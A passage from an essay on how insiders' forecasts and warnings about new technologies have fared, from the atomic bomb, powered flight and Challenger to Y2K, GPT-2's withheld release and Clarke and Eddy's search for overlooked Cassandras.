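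Szilard was right about this chain reaction but wrong about most of the details. He suspected that beryllium would work, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He took Rutherford a different version, which used protons and alpha particles and could not have worked. He said afterwards that Rutherford had thrown him out. Other British physicists weren't interested. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In the last days of 1938, after another promising element had failed, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium.

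An outsider in 1934 would have had good reason to side with Rutherford over Szilard. Rutherford had the laboratory, the record and the measurements, while Szilard had a mechanism but no material that could make it work. The outsider could still have noticed that Rutherford's figures were for protons and gave very little information about neutrons.

### Fermi's ten per cent

The discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium, surprised nearly everyone who might have predicted it. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer gave a colleague a mistaken proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons.

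If uranium released enough neutrons when it split, a chain reaction was possible. Leo Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing their results in case they helped Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who knew as much about neutrons as anyone alive, responded with "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard recounted this exchange from memory some twenty years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the danger of AI, retells it.

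Fermi's 10% estimate may have been reasonable, since nobody had yet looked for the neutrons, but he was wrong to treat 10% as small enough to ignore. He and Szilard disagreed less about the physics than about what it meant to be cautious. Fermi thought it meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one.

An experiment settled the physics part of the argument. In March 1939 both men's teams at Columbia University found the neutrons, and Fermi agreed for a while to delay publication. In December 1942 he ran the first nuclear reactor.

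### 600 grams

Even if a reactor could work, leading physicists had strong reasons to doubt that a practical bomb could be built. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slowing the neutrons down avoids this problem, but a reaction that depends on slow neutrons takes so long that the uranium would blow itself apart with only about the force of an ordinary explosive. The rare form, uranium-235, splits much more easily, but in April 1939 Bohr thought that separating enough of it would take the efforts of an entire country. Even Szilard expected a bomb to be too heavy for an aeroplane.

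In Britain, Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make such a bomb. Frederick Lindemann, who advised Winston Churchill and usually disagreed with Tizard, agreed with him on this.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at Birmingham University, asked in early 1940 how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Frisch had once concluded that a chain reaction was impossible because there was still uranium in the ground. In their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls (1940) assumed that almost every neutron that hit a uranium-235 nucleus would split it and release 2.3 more on average. They estimated that a fast neutron would travel 2.6 cm before it hit one. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface first. The two physicists calculated that a sphere becomes explosive when its radius is more than 0.8 times that distance, and that metallic uranium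 would weigh about 15 grams per cubic centimetre:

radius = 0.8 × 2.6 cm ≈ 2.1 cm

mass = (4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams

That sphere would be about the size of a golf ball, whereas other physicists had expected to need tons of the metal. Each new generation of neutrons would take less than three billionths of a second, which is fast enough for much of the energy to be released before the metal could fly apart.

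Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235. The modern value is about 46 kg, more than 75 times their figure, as Reed explains in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). They had overestimated how easily a neutron splits uranium-235, which made their radius about four times too small, and the mass depends on the cube of the radius. But their conclusion still held, because an aeroplane can carry 46 kg too. Reed judges the analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). The mistake may even have helped, since 46 kg would have looked much harder to produce.

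Bohr was far more famous than either of them, but anyone with the training could check their arithmetic. Tizard passed the memorandum to the physicist George Thomson, who had been unenthusiastic about Szilard's chain reaction a few years earlier. Thomson's group, the MAUD Committee (1941), reported that it had started "with more skepticism than belief". According to *The British Mission*, the committee's research programme had found nothing that contradicted the prediction by the end of 1940.

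The committee concluded that a bomb could be built with about 25 lb of uranium-235. It thought a plant costing about £5 million could produce the material for one by the end of 1943. The first bombs exploded in 1945, and the American project cost $2 billion, though that paid for several ways of making the material. The committee was right that a bomb was possible but underestimated the time and money needed, as people planning their own projects usually do.

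### The report in the safe

American officials heard early that a bomb might be possible. Fermi briefed the US Navy in March 1939, but it was more interested in power for submarines and offered $1,500 for research. Einstein's letter of 2 August 1939, which Szilard had drafted, reached President Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who ran the national standards laboratory, and it received $6,000. At its first meeting, the army's representative argued that morale wins wars, not weapons.

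When the British findings arrived in 1941, Briggs put them in his safe without showing them to his committee. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, found this out when he flew to Washington, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017). He persuaded Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist, and the message reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research.

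The safe may not have caused much delay. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of how the bomb was made, reports that Bush had already received a draft through the American office in London that July. It attributes his change of mind to both the specific plans and the high standing of the scientists who wrote them. So reputation still helped in Washington, though it hadn't settled the physics. By early December the Americans had checked the main conclusions for themselves.

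The full American commitment came about 21 months after the memorandum. But for most of 1939, the officials who did little were following the majority view among physicists. Germany acted quickly and still never built a bomb. Its officials held a conference on uranium within a week of a French paper on neutrons in April 1939, and by September it was the only power with a military office for nuclear fission.

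Newspapers discussed a uranium bomb well before most officials did. In the spring of 1939, William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles wide. He was right that a bomb was possible, which Bohr and Tizard doubted at the time. But he ignored the more cautious estimates physicists had given at a meeting the week before, and readers had no way to tell which of his claims were sound and which were fantasy.

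### Powered flight

Simon Newcomb, who became famous for doubting that people would fly, was an outside expert. He was one of the world's best-known astronomers but had no experience building flying machines. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of an article he wrote in 1903, gives his main argument. If an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area to hold it up.

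In 1901 Newcomb predicted that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect, as Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) records. In October 1903 he asked how an aeroplane could stop, since he thought it would fall as soon as it slowed. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew less than two months later.

The rule about size is correct, and aircraft designers still have to deal with it. But Newcomb claimed to have shown much more. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, he wrote that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Rutherford could reasonably point to the words "present knowledge" in his defence, because nuclear power needed a discovery that nobody had yet made. Newcomb could not, because the Wrights used wood, cotton cloth and a petrol engine, and glider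 pilots had been landing safely for more than a decade.

Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season with their gliders, that men would not fly for 50 years. He admitted this in a 1908 speech, reprinted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, and said he had avoided predictions ever since. But the brothers went on to build a small wind tunnel and test about 200 wing shapes, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control. This progress made Wilbur's forecast out of date within about a year, but hardly anyone outside their workshop knew about it.

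In 1903, the *New York Times* guessed that flight would take between one million and ten million years, IFLScience reports. A flying machine by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just fallen into the Potomac. After the Wright brothers succeeded, most newspapers ignored the story or got it wrong. One of the first accurate eyewitness accounts of their flights appeared in a beekeeping magazine in January 1905. The US Army, which had spent $50,000 on Langley's machine, turned the brothers down in 1905 and didn't sign a contract with them until 1908.

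The Wrights were partly to blame. They feared that rivals would copy their machine, so they refused to demonstrate it until a buyer had signed a contract. Their first official public flights came in 1908, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*. Until then most people had to take the word of two bicycle makers from Ohio, and their doubt was understandable. But in 1904 and 1905 the brothers flew over a field beside a tram line, and an army officer or a reporter could have gone there and asked the neighbours.

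### Rockets

Robert Goddard, an American physics professor, argued in a paper published by the Smithsonian that a rocket could reach extreme altitudes and perhaps the Moon. In January 1920 a *New York Times* editorial replied that he seemed to lack the knowledge taught in high schools, because a rocket in space would have nothing to push against. But a rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards, so it doesn't need air to push on, and Goddard had tested this by firing small rockets in a vacuum chamber. The newspaper published a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. A competent physics teacher could have settled the dispute without Goddard's inside knowledge of his experiments.

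In 1943, British scientists disagreed about whether reports of a German long-range rocket, later called the V-2, were true. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, had accounts from agents and prisoners as well as aerial photographs of the test site, and he believed the rocket was real. Lindemann, who had taught Jones at Oxford and was now Lord Cherwell, saw much of the same evidence but suggested that the objects in the photographs were dummies, meant to distract Britain from something else.

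Britain's rocket specialists had encouraged doubts that Germany could build a long-range rocket. They worked with solid fuel, and calculated that a solid-fuel rocket with the necessary range would be absurdly heavy. The Germans were using alcohol and liquid oxygen, and their first V-2s hit London in September 1944. The specialists' inside knowledge of British rockets had misled them about German ones.

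Most people know this dispute from Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), which naturally emphasises his own success. Cherwell was right about some things. He thought a pilotless aircraft was more likely than a rocket, and the V-1 flying bomb did arrive three months before the V-2. He also thought such a rocket would be a poor use of German resources. Each V-2 delivered about a ton of explosive at great expense, and more people died as forced labourers making V-2s than from their explosions.

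### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s, insiders at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California disagreed about their own technology. They were trying to build a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In December 1983 Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, thought this was far too optimistic and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director wouldn't let him send it.

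A year later Teller told officials that a device the size of a desk might eventually shoot down the Soviet Union's entire force of land-based missiles. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. The journalist William Broad tells the story in *Teller's War* (1992). Both men could see the results of the secret tests, so access can't explain their disagreement. The results were also in doubt, because scientists at Los Alamos, a rival laboratory, had argued that the instruments made the beam look brighter than it was.

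Officials in Washington could have believed either man and still been relying on an insider. A better source appeared in 1987, when the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, published a study of laser and particle-beam weapons. Its panel had access to classified results but didn't run the programme. The panel found that it would take at least ten more years of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work, and that much of the physics behind the X-ray laser still needed testing. The laser had still not reached the "engineering phase" when the government dropped it in 1992. The end of the Cold War contributed to that decision, so the cancellation doesn't prove that the weapon was impossible.

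### Simon and Minsky

Newcomb and the British rocket specialists each ruled out a technology because the methods they had considered couldn't produce it. The early leaders of AI made the opposite mistake and expected a method that had solved small problems to solve large ones.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

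These men had some of the best access in the world and had seen real progress. Newell and Simon's own program had proved dozens of theorems from a famous logic textbook. But it searched through possible steps, and the number of possible paths grows very fast as proofs get longer. With ten choices at each step, a five-step proof has 100,000 possible paths and a 20-step proof has 100 billion billion. Faster computers alone could not keep up with that growth, and the researchers didn't yet know how hard it would be to find good shortcuts.

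A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about 30 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. AI's recent success in mathematics makes their general expectation look much better than it did in the 1980s. But their dates were useless for planning, and the world without human work predicted for 1985 still hasn't arrived.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

Most of the errors so far were about capability, but Orville Wright made one about adoption. He thought the aeroplane would never do much passenger business, according to a newspaper article reprinted in Northeastern NC Stories' *Aeroplane's Limitations as Seen by an Expert* (2020). Hardly anyone knew more than he did about what the machine could do, but air travel came to depend on better engines, airports and customers who didn't exist yet.

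Company leaders' forecasts for driverless cars were wrong. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. The companies' cars could already handle most journeys, and their leaders assumed the cars would soon handle the remaining ones.

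The remaining problems were rare events, which are slow to find and test. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Even a flawless demonstration of a few thousand miles could therefore reveal very little about their fatality rate.

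Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, about three years after Brin's date. In early 2026 it said it was providing some 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The cars clearly work in those places, but their journeys are still a tiny share of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, partly because the company has to buy expensive cars, prepare each new area and get permission to operate. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024, so the industry's timetable proved wrong nearly everywhere.

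Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton was an insider in AI but not in medicine. He had good evidence that software was getting better at recognising images, but much less evidence about how hospitals work.

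He was too early about reading images specifically, but not absurd. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the usual method, while radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial covered only one kind of scan, and radiologists still made the decisions. Many other products do well on images like those they were trained on but worse on images from a different hospital.

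His advice about training was much more mistaken. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Mousa cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If AI makes scans quicker to read, doctors may order more of them, which is another reason demand for radiologists needn't fall.

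Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten years he allowed have now passed, and in 2026 hospitals use AI widely in radiology but are still training and hiring radiologists. A medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade when radiologists were in short supply, even if AI eventually does read every scan.

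## How have insiders' warnings of danger turned out?

The Wrights' public flights proved Newcomb wrong. A warning of danger is harder to check, because the people who hear it may act on it. If they ignore it and the disaster happens, the warning was true. If they ignore it and nothing happens, it may have been a false alarm, or they may have been lucky. If they take precautions and nothing happens, they may never learn whether the precautions were necessary.

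### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's two booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes their testimony.

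Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Pressure at ignition pushed the joints slightly open, and the rings had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second to keep the hot gas in. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

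Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Gas had leaked past the main ring in two joints and left black soot. His colleague Arnie Thompson then squeezed a ring between two metal plates and pulled the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. That July, Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice-president in writing that the joint could fail and kill a crew.

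The forecast for the Challenger launch was 26–29°F (about −3 to −2°C). The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (about 12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

### A weak case for a sound recommendation

When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was moving things "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F in October 1985 had also left soot behind a ring. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker and more extensive, but he had only those two flights to compare.

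Some of Thiokol's own results gave reason to doubt the warning. Four test motors had fired successfully on the ground with rings at 47–50°F. The rings had also sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F, though those tests did not use a real joint. A ring could lose 0.125 inches of rubber and still seal, and the most any ring had lost so far in that type of joint was 0.053 inches. In August 1985, Thiokol's managers had joined in telling NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while they improved the joint. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, later testified that the data were "not totally conclusive" but showed things going in the wrong direction, according to the Rogers Commission.

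Stronger evidence existed, but nobody had put it together. The managers compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Rings had suffered damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

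(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3%

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that one good graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the Challenger launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn it that night because they had O-ring temperatures for only the two sooty flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the weather at the other launches, but nobody had sent it. He was defending his own conduct, but he and his co-authors admit that two flights are a weak basis for a trend. Tufte was probably right about what the full record showed, but unfair to the engineers, who didn't have it. Still, NASA and Thiokol had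 had a year since the cold flight to assemble that record.

### Why the managers overruled them

George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said such a limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

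Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation not to launch.

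Lund told the commission that NASA had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that evening he had tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to please a major customer, though Mason testified that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Four of the most senior officials responsible for the launch said they had never heard about Thiokol's objection.

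### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. The answers he reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

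The history of rocketry supported the engineers. About 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might get the figure a little below 1 in 100.

The managers also misread the damage to the rings. Gas had burned the rings to only a third of the depth that would make them fail, so the managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers hadn't meant the rings to burn at all. A crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge doesn't show that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

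Not every engineer was cautious. For the shuttle's main engines alone, NASA's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, said 1 in 10,000. This doesn't fit MacKenzie's certainty trough very well, since the engineers who built the engines were much more confident in them than those at NASA who supervised the work.

Even 1 in 100 was probably too optimistic. NASA's safety office later put the risk of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight, according to a news report reproduced by collectSPACE. Those figures may be somewhat high, because they imply that NASA had only about a 7% chance, (8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵, of getting through the first 24 flights without a disaster, as it did. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights,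 or about 1 in 68.

### What an impartial listener should have concluded

A listener that night who knew the history of solid-fuel rockets could have given each of the two boosters a 1 in 100 chance of failing, for a starting risk of about 2%. If engineers are three times as likely to object this strongly before a launch that will fail as before one that won't, their objections should have raised that estimate to about 6%. The ratio is a guess, but a modest one, because their employer wanted to satisfy NASA and that gave them a reason not to object.

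A listener who started from the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 and took the warning just as seriously would put the risk at about 3 in 100,000 and launch. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the starting estimate, which the listener could have checked against the record of other rockets without understanding O-rings.

The consequences of delay were also easy to understand. Early that evening, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Even a delay of several days would have been well worth it to reduce the risk to seven people by a few percentage points. The listener should have concluded that NASA should wait even though the engineers hadn't shown that cold caused the leaks.

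Statisticians who later analysed the earlier flights estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. So Challenger may well have had a better than even chance of returning safely. If it had returned, many people would have remembered Boisjoly as the man who nearly cancelled a good launch, even though his advice would have been just as sound.

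### A true warning that people heeded

A warning that leads to precautions can still prove true if the danger arrives anyway, as happened at the Onagawa nuclear power station in Japan. When Tohoku Electric was planning the station, Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, insisted on a site much higher above the sea than his colleagues thought necessary. According to people who worked with him, he had in mind a huge tsunami that struck the region in 869. The company built the station 14.8 metres above the sea.

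In March 2011 an earthquake lowered the ground at Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant by about a metre, and a tsunami of about 13 metres followed. The plant shut down safely. At Fukushima Daiichi, further down the coast, the main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the water flooded them and caused three meltdowns. Engineers at its owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research instead of building defences.

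Hirai's warning could still be tested after the precaution was taken, because a sea wall can't prevent an earthquake. When a company fixes a dangerous machine after an engineer complains, it usually doesn't get such clear evidence that the engineer was right.

### False alarms

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine influenza. Government scientists, who saw the laboratory results before anyone else, feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and the United States set out to vaccinate everybody. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. No pandemic came, but the vaccine can't have stopped the virus, which had infected about 230 soldiers and disappeared from the base months before the first vaccination. The programme caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

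Clear false alarms are rarer than people often suppose. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that didn't exist. They judged only four to be false alarms, including swine flu and the sweetener saccharin. In most of the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or the government had never regulated it.

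The share of warnings that are false may be higher than four in 88. Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of needless regulation, and a mistaken warning that officials sensibly ignored would seldom appear on such a list. Their chapter also belongs to a series whose other cases are mostly true warnings that governments neglected. For example, the first volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. Such cases show how long people can ignore a true warning, but can't be used to estimate how many warnings are true.

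### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried about their own experiments. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest work.

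About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They agreed to keep ruling out a few experiments and to resume most others under safety rules, with stricter rules for experiments judged more dangerous. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The US government issued its own rules in 1976, based largely on those from Asilomar.

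Scientists then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a virus that infects mice into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The government began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. Berg wrote in the journal *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since then had harmed public health.

Given this record, the original danger was probably small, since scientists went on to do the same work with far fewer precautions. A similar record under the original rules would have been weaker evidence, because the sealed laboratories might have prevented any harm.

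The caution was still reasonable, given what people knew in 1975. Nobody had measured the risk, an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall, and the letter delayed some experiments for less than a year. The later rules disrupted research more. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed because of contamination. Watson came to regret signing the letter. But the scientists had chosen precautions they could loosen as they learned more, so their mistake about the size of the danger did fairly little harm.

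The biologists were judging a physical risk in their own field, and they could soon test it. They left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda, so the meeting is poor evidence of how well insiders handle those questions.

### The year 2000 bug

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, and Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" made the problem more widely known in 1993. Governments and companies then spent perhaps $300 billion or more checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

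The programmers who warned about the year 2000 bug were right that it existed. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a program miscalculated mothers' ages for several months in 2000, and 154 women received wrong results from a Down's syndrome test. Anyone who read the code could have confirmed that a program like this would fail.

Countries and businesses that did less to prepare provide some evidence about whether unrepaired computers would have caused widespread blackouts or financial chaos. Italy and Russia started late and spent relatively little, but they had few serious problems. The many small businesses that hadn't prepared also had few. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was wasted, and that organisations could have repaired less important systems after they failed.

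The comparison isn't entirely fair, because late starters used software that international suppliers had already corrected, and some of them depended less on computers. A proper test would need a country that had made no repairs, and there wasn't one. It seems likely that the repairs prevented a great many expensive failures, that some of the money was wasted, and that the most frightening predictions would have been wrong even if the world had done much less. Programmers judged the code reliably, but they knew less about how well a power company could cope when its billing system broke.

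### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It therefore held back the full model until November, releasing a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

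By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. People surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's articles a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so withholding the full model achieved little. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Misuse is also hard to observe, because spam written by a good language model looks like spam written by a person.

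Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity by exaggerating the danger. Academics complained that they couldn't check a claim about a model they weren't allowed to use. Others doubted that secrecy would work, and in August 2019 two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the model, made with about $50,000 of computing.

The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm. The full model has been public since 2019, and no wave of harm followed from it. OpenAI was right about the general kind of misuse but expected it several years too early. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than 1,000 sites filled with unreliable articles written by AI models much stronger than GPT-2.

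If people hear that one model is too dangerous to release and then find it harmless, they may pay less attention to a similar warning about a far more capable model. An outsider should treat the second warning as a claim about a different system, while remembering that the same company has overestimated a danger before.

### Clarke and Eddy's search for Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy wrote *Warnings* (2017) to help governments identify, in advance, people who foresee disasters but are not believed. Both are former security officials, and Clarke had warned the White House about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. The book describes disasters that somebody predicted, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and draws from them 24 factors in four groups. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) lists all the factors.

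| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | It has never happened before; experts wrongly agree that it won't; it is too big to grasp; it sounds outlandish; it is too obvious to notice; a response is available |
| The decision makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; the agenda is full; the subject is too complex for them; they dislike the remedy on ideological grounds; they lack courage; they settle for half-measures; they can't recognise the unusual |
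| The person warning | Proven technical expert; relies on data; thinks differently from others; questions accepted views; feels personally responsible; is very anxious; has an off-putting personality |
| The critics | They demand more certainty than is possible; they have money or reputations at stake; they aren't experts; they say that now is not the time |

Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, explains that Clarke and Eddy want an analyst to use these factors as a guide to judgement rather than add them up into a score. Boisjoly's case fits most of them. He was an expert who had examined the damaged rings himself, NASA had never lost a shuttle in flight, and the officials who could stop the launch didn't know there was an argument about it.

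But these factors often describe people who turn out to be wrong too. De Jager was an expert who warned of an unprecedented, outlandish problem that had a remedy, and many of his critics were not programmers. Several of the factors explain why people ignore a warning, but people would ignore a false warning for the same reasons.

The book's main weakness is that Clarke and Eddy chose the seven historical cases because the warner was right. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) describes them as "accurate visions of looming disasters". Nobody can learn from such a sample whether a trait is more common among people who are right than among those who are wrong.

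Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 warnings are true and that 90% of the true ones rely on data. A study of only the true warnings would make reliance on data look like an excellent test. But if 45% of the false warnings also rely on data, 18 true warnings and 441 false ones would pass. A warning that passed would be about 4% likely to be true, up from 2%.

Bayesian Investor, who invests professionally, raises this problem with the book's financial cases. Thousands of competent people claim some company is in trouble, and their correct warnings look much like their mistaken ones. For example, the book praises the analyst Meredith Whitney for predicting Citigroup's troubles before the 2008 crisis. In December 2010 Whitney predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and local governments within about a year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing close to that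 happened. By the book's criteria, Whitney deserved at least as much attention for the second prediction as for the first.

Bayesian Investor applied the factors to the warnings about Madoff and got a fairly low priority, even though the factors came partly from that case. The book also mentions a Japanese nuclear site where officials did listen, but the reviewer found little to distinguish the successful warner except perhaps more confidence or a louder voice.

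Clarke has suggested a more promising sign that a warning is sound. MIT News reports that he told an audience at MIT that true Cassandras give their data to other experts and challenge them to find a mistake. Someone with a weak case has more to lose by doing this. But if the claim can't yet be tested, the experts' failure to prove it wrong is weak evidence that it's right, and Clarke offers no figures on how many mistaken people issue the same challenge.

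The second half of the book applies the method to current warnings, including those about AI, pandemics and asteroids. Garber notes that it also proposes a National Warning Office in the White House. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says the experts behind these warnings are "very likely to be right", but the seven earlier cases can't support that claim.

### How often are whistleblowers right?

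Measuring how often warnings prove right requires counting them as they arrive. Company hotlines do this for reports of misconduct. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of organisations, has found in recent years that the typical organisation substantiates a little over 40% of the reports it investigates and closes. Many of the rest may also be true, because an investigator can fail to find enough evidence. Employers also judge the complaints against themselves, so they may reject some that an outsider would uphold.

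Figures from other offices are very different. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 financial year and paid awards to 68 people, fewer than four for every 1,000 tips. This ratio understates how many tips were true, because the awards were for earlier tips and the commission pays only when a case leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees, orders investigations into only a small share of them, and those investigations usually confirm at least part of what the employee said. A rate near 40% is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary workplace report, but the figure depends heavily on who screens the reports and what they count as a success.

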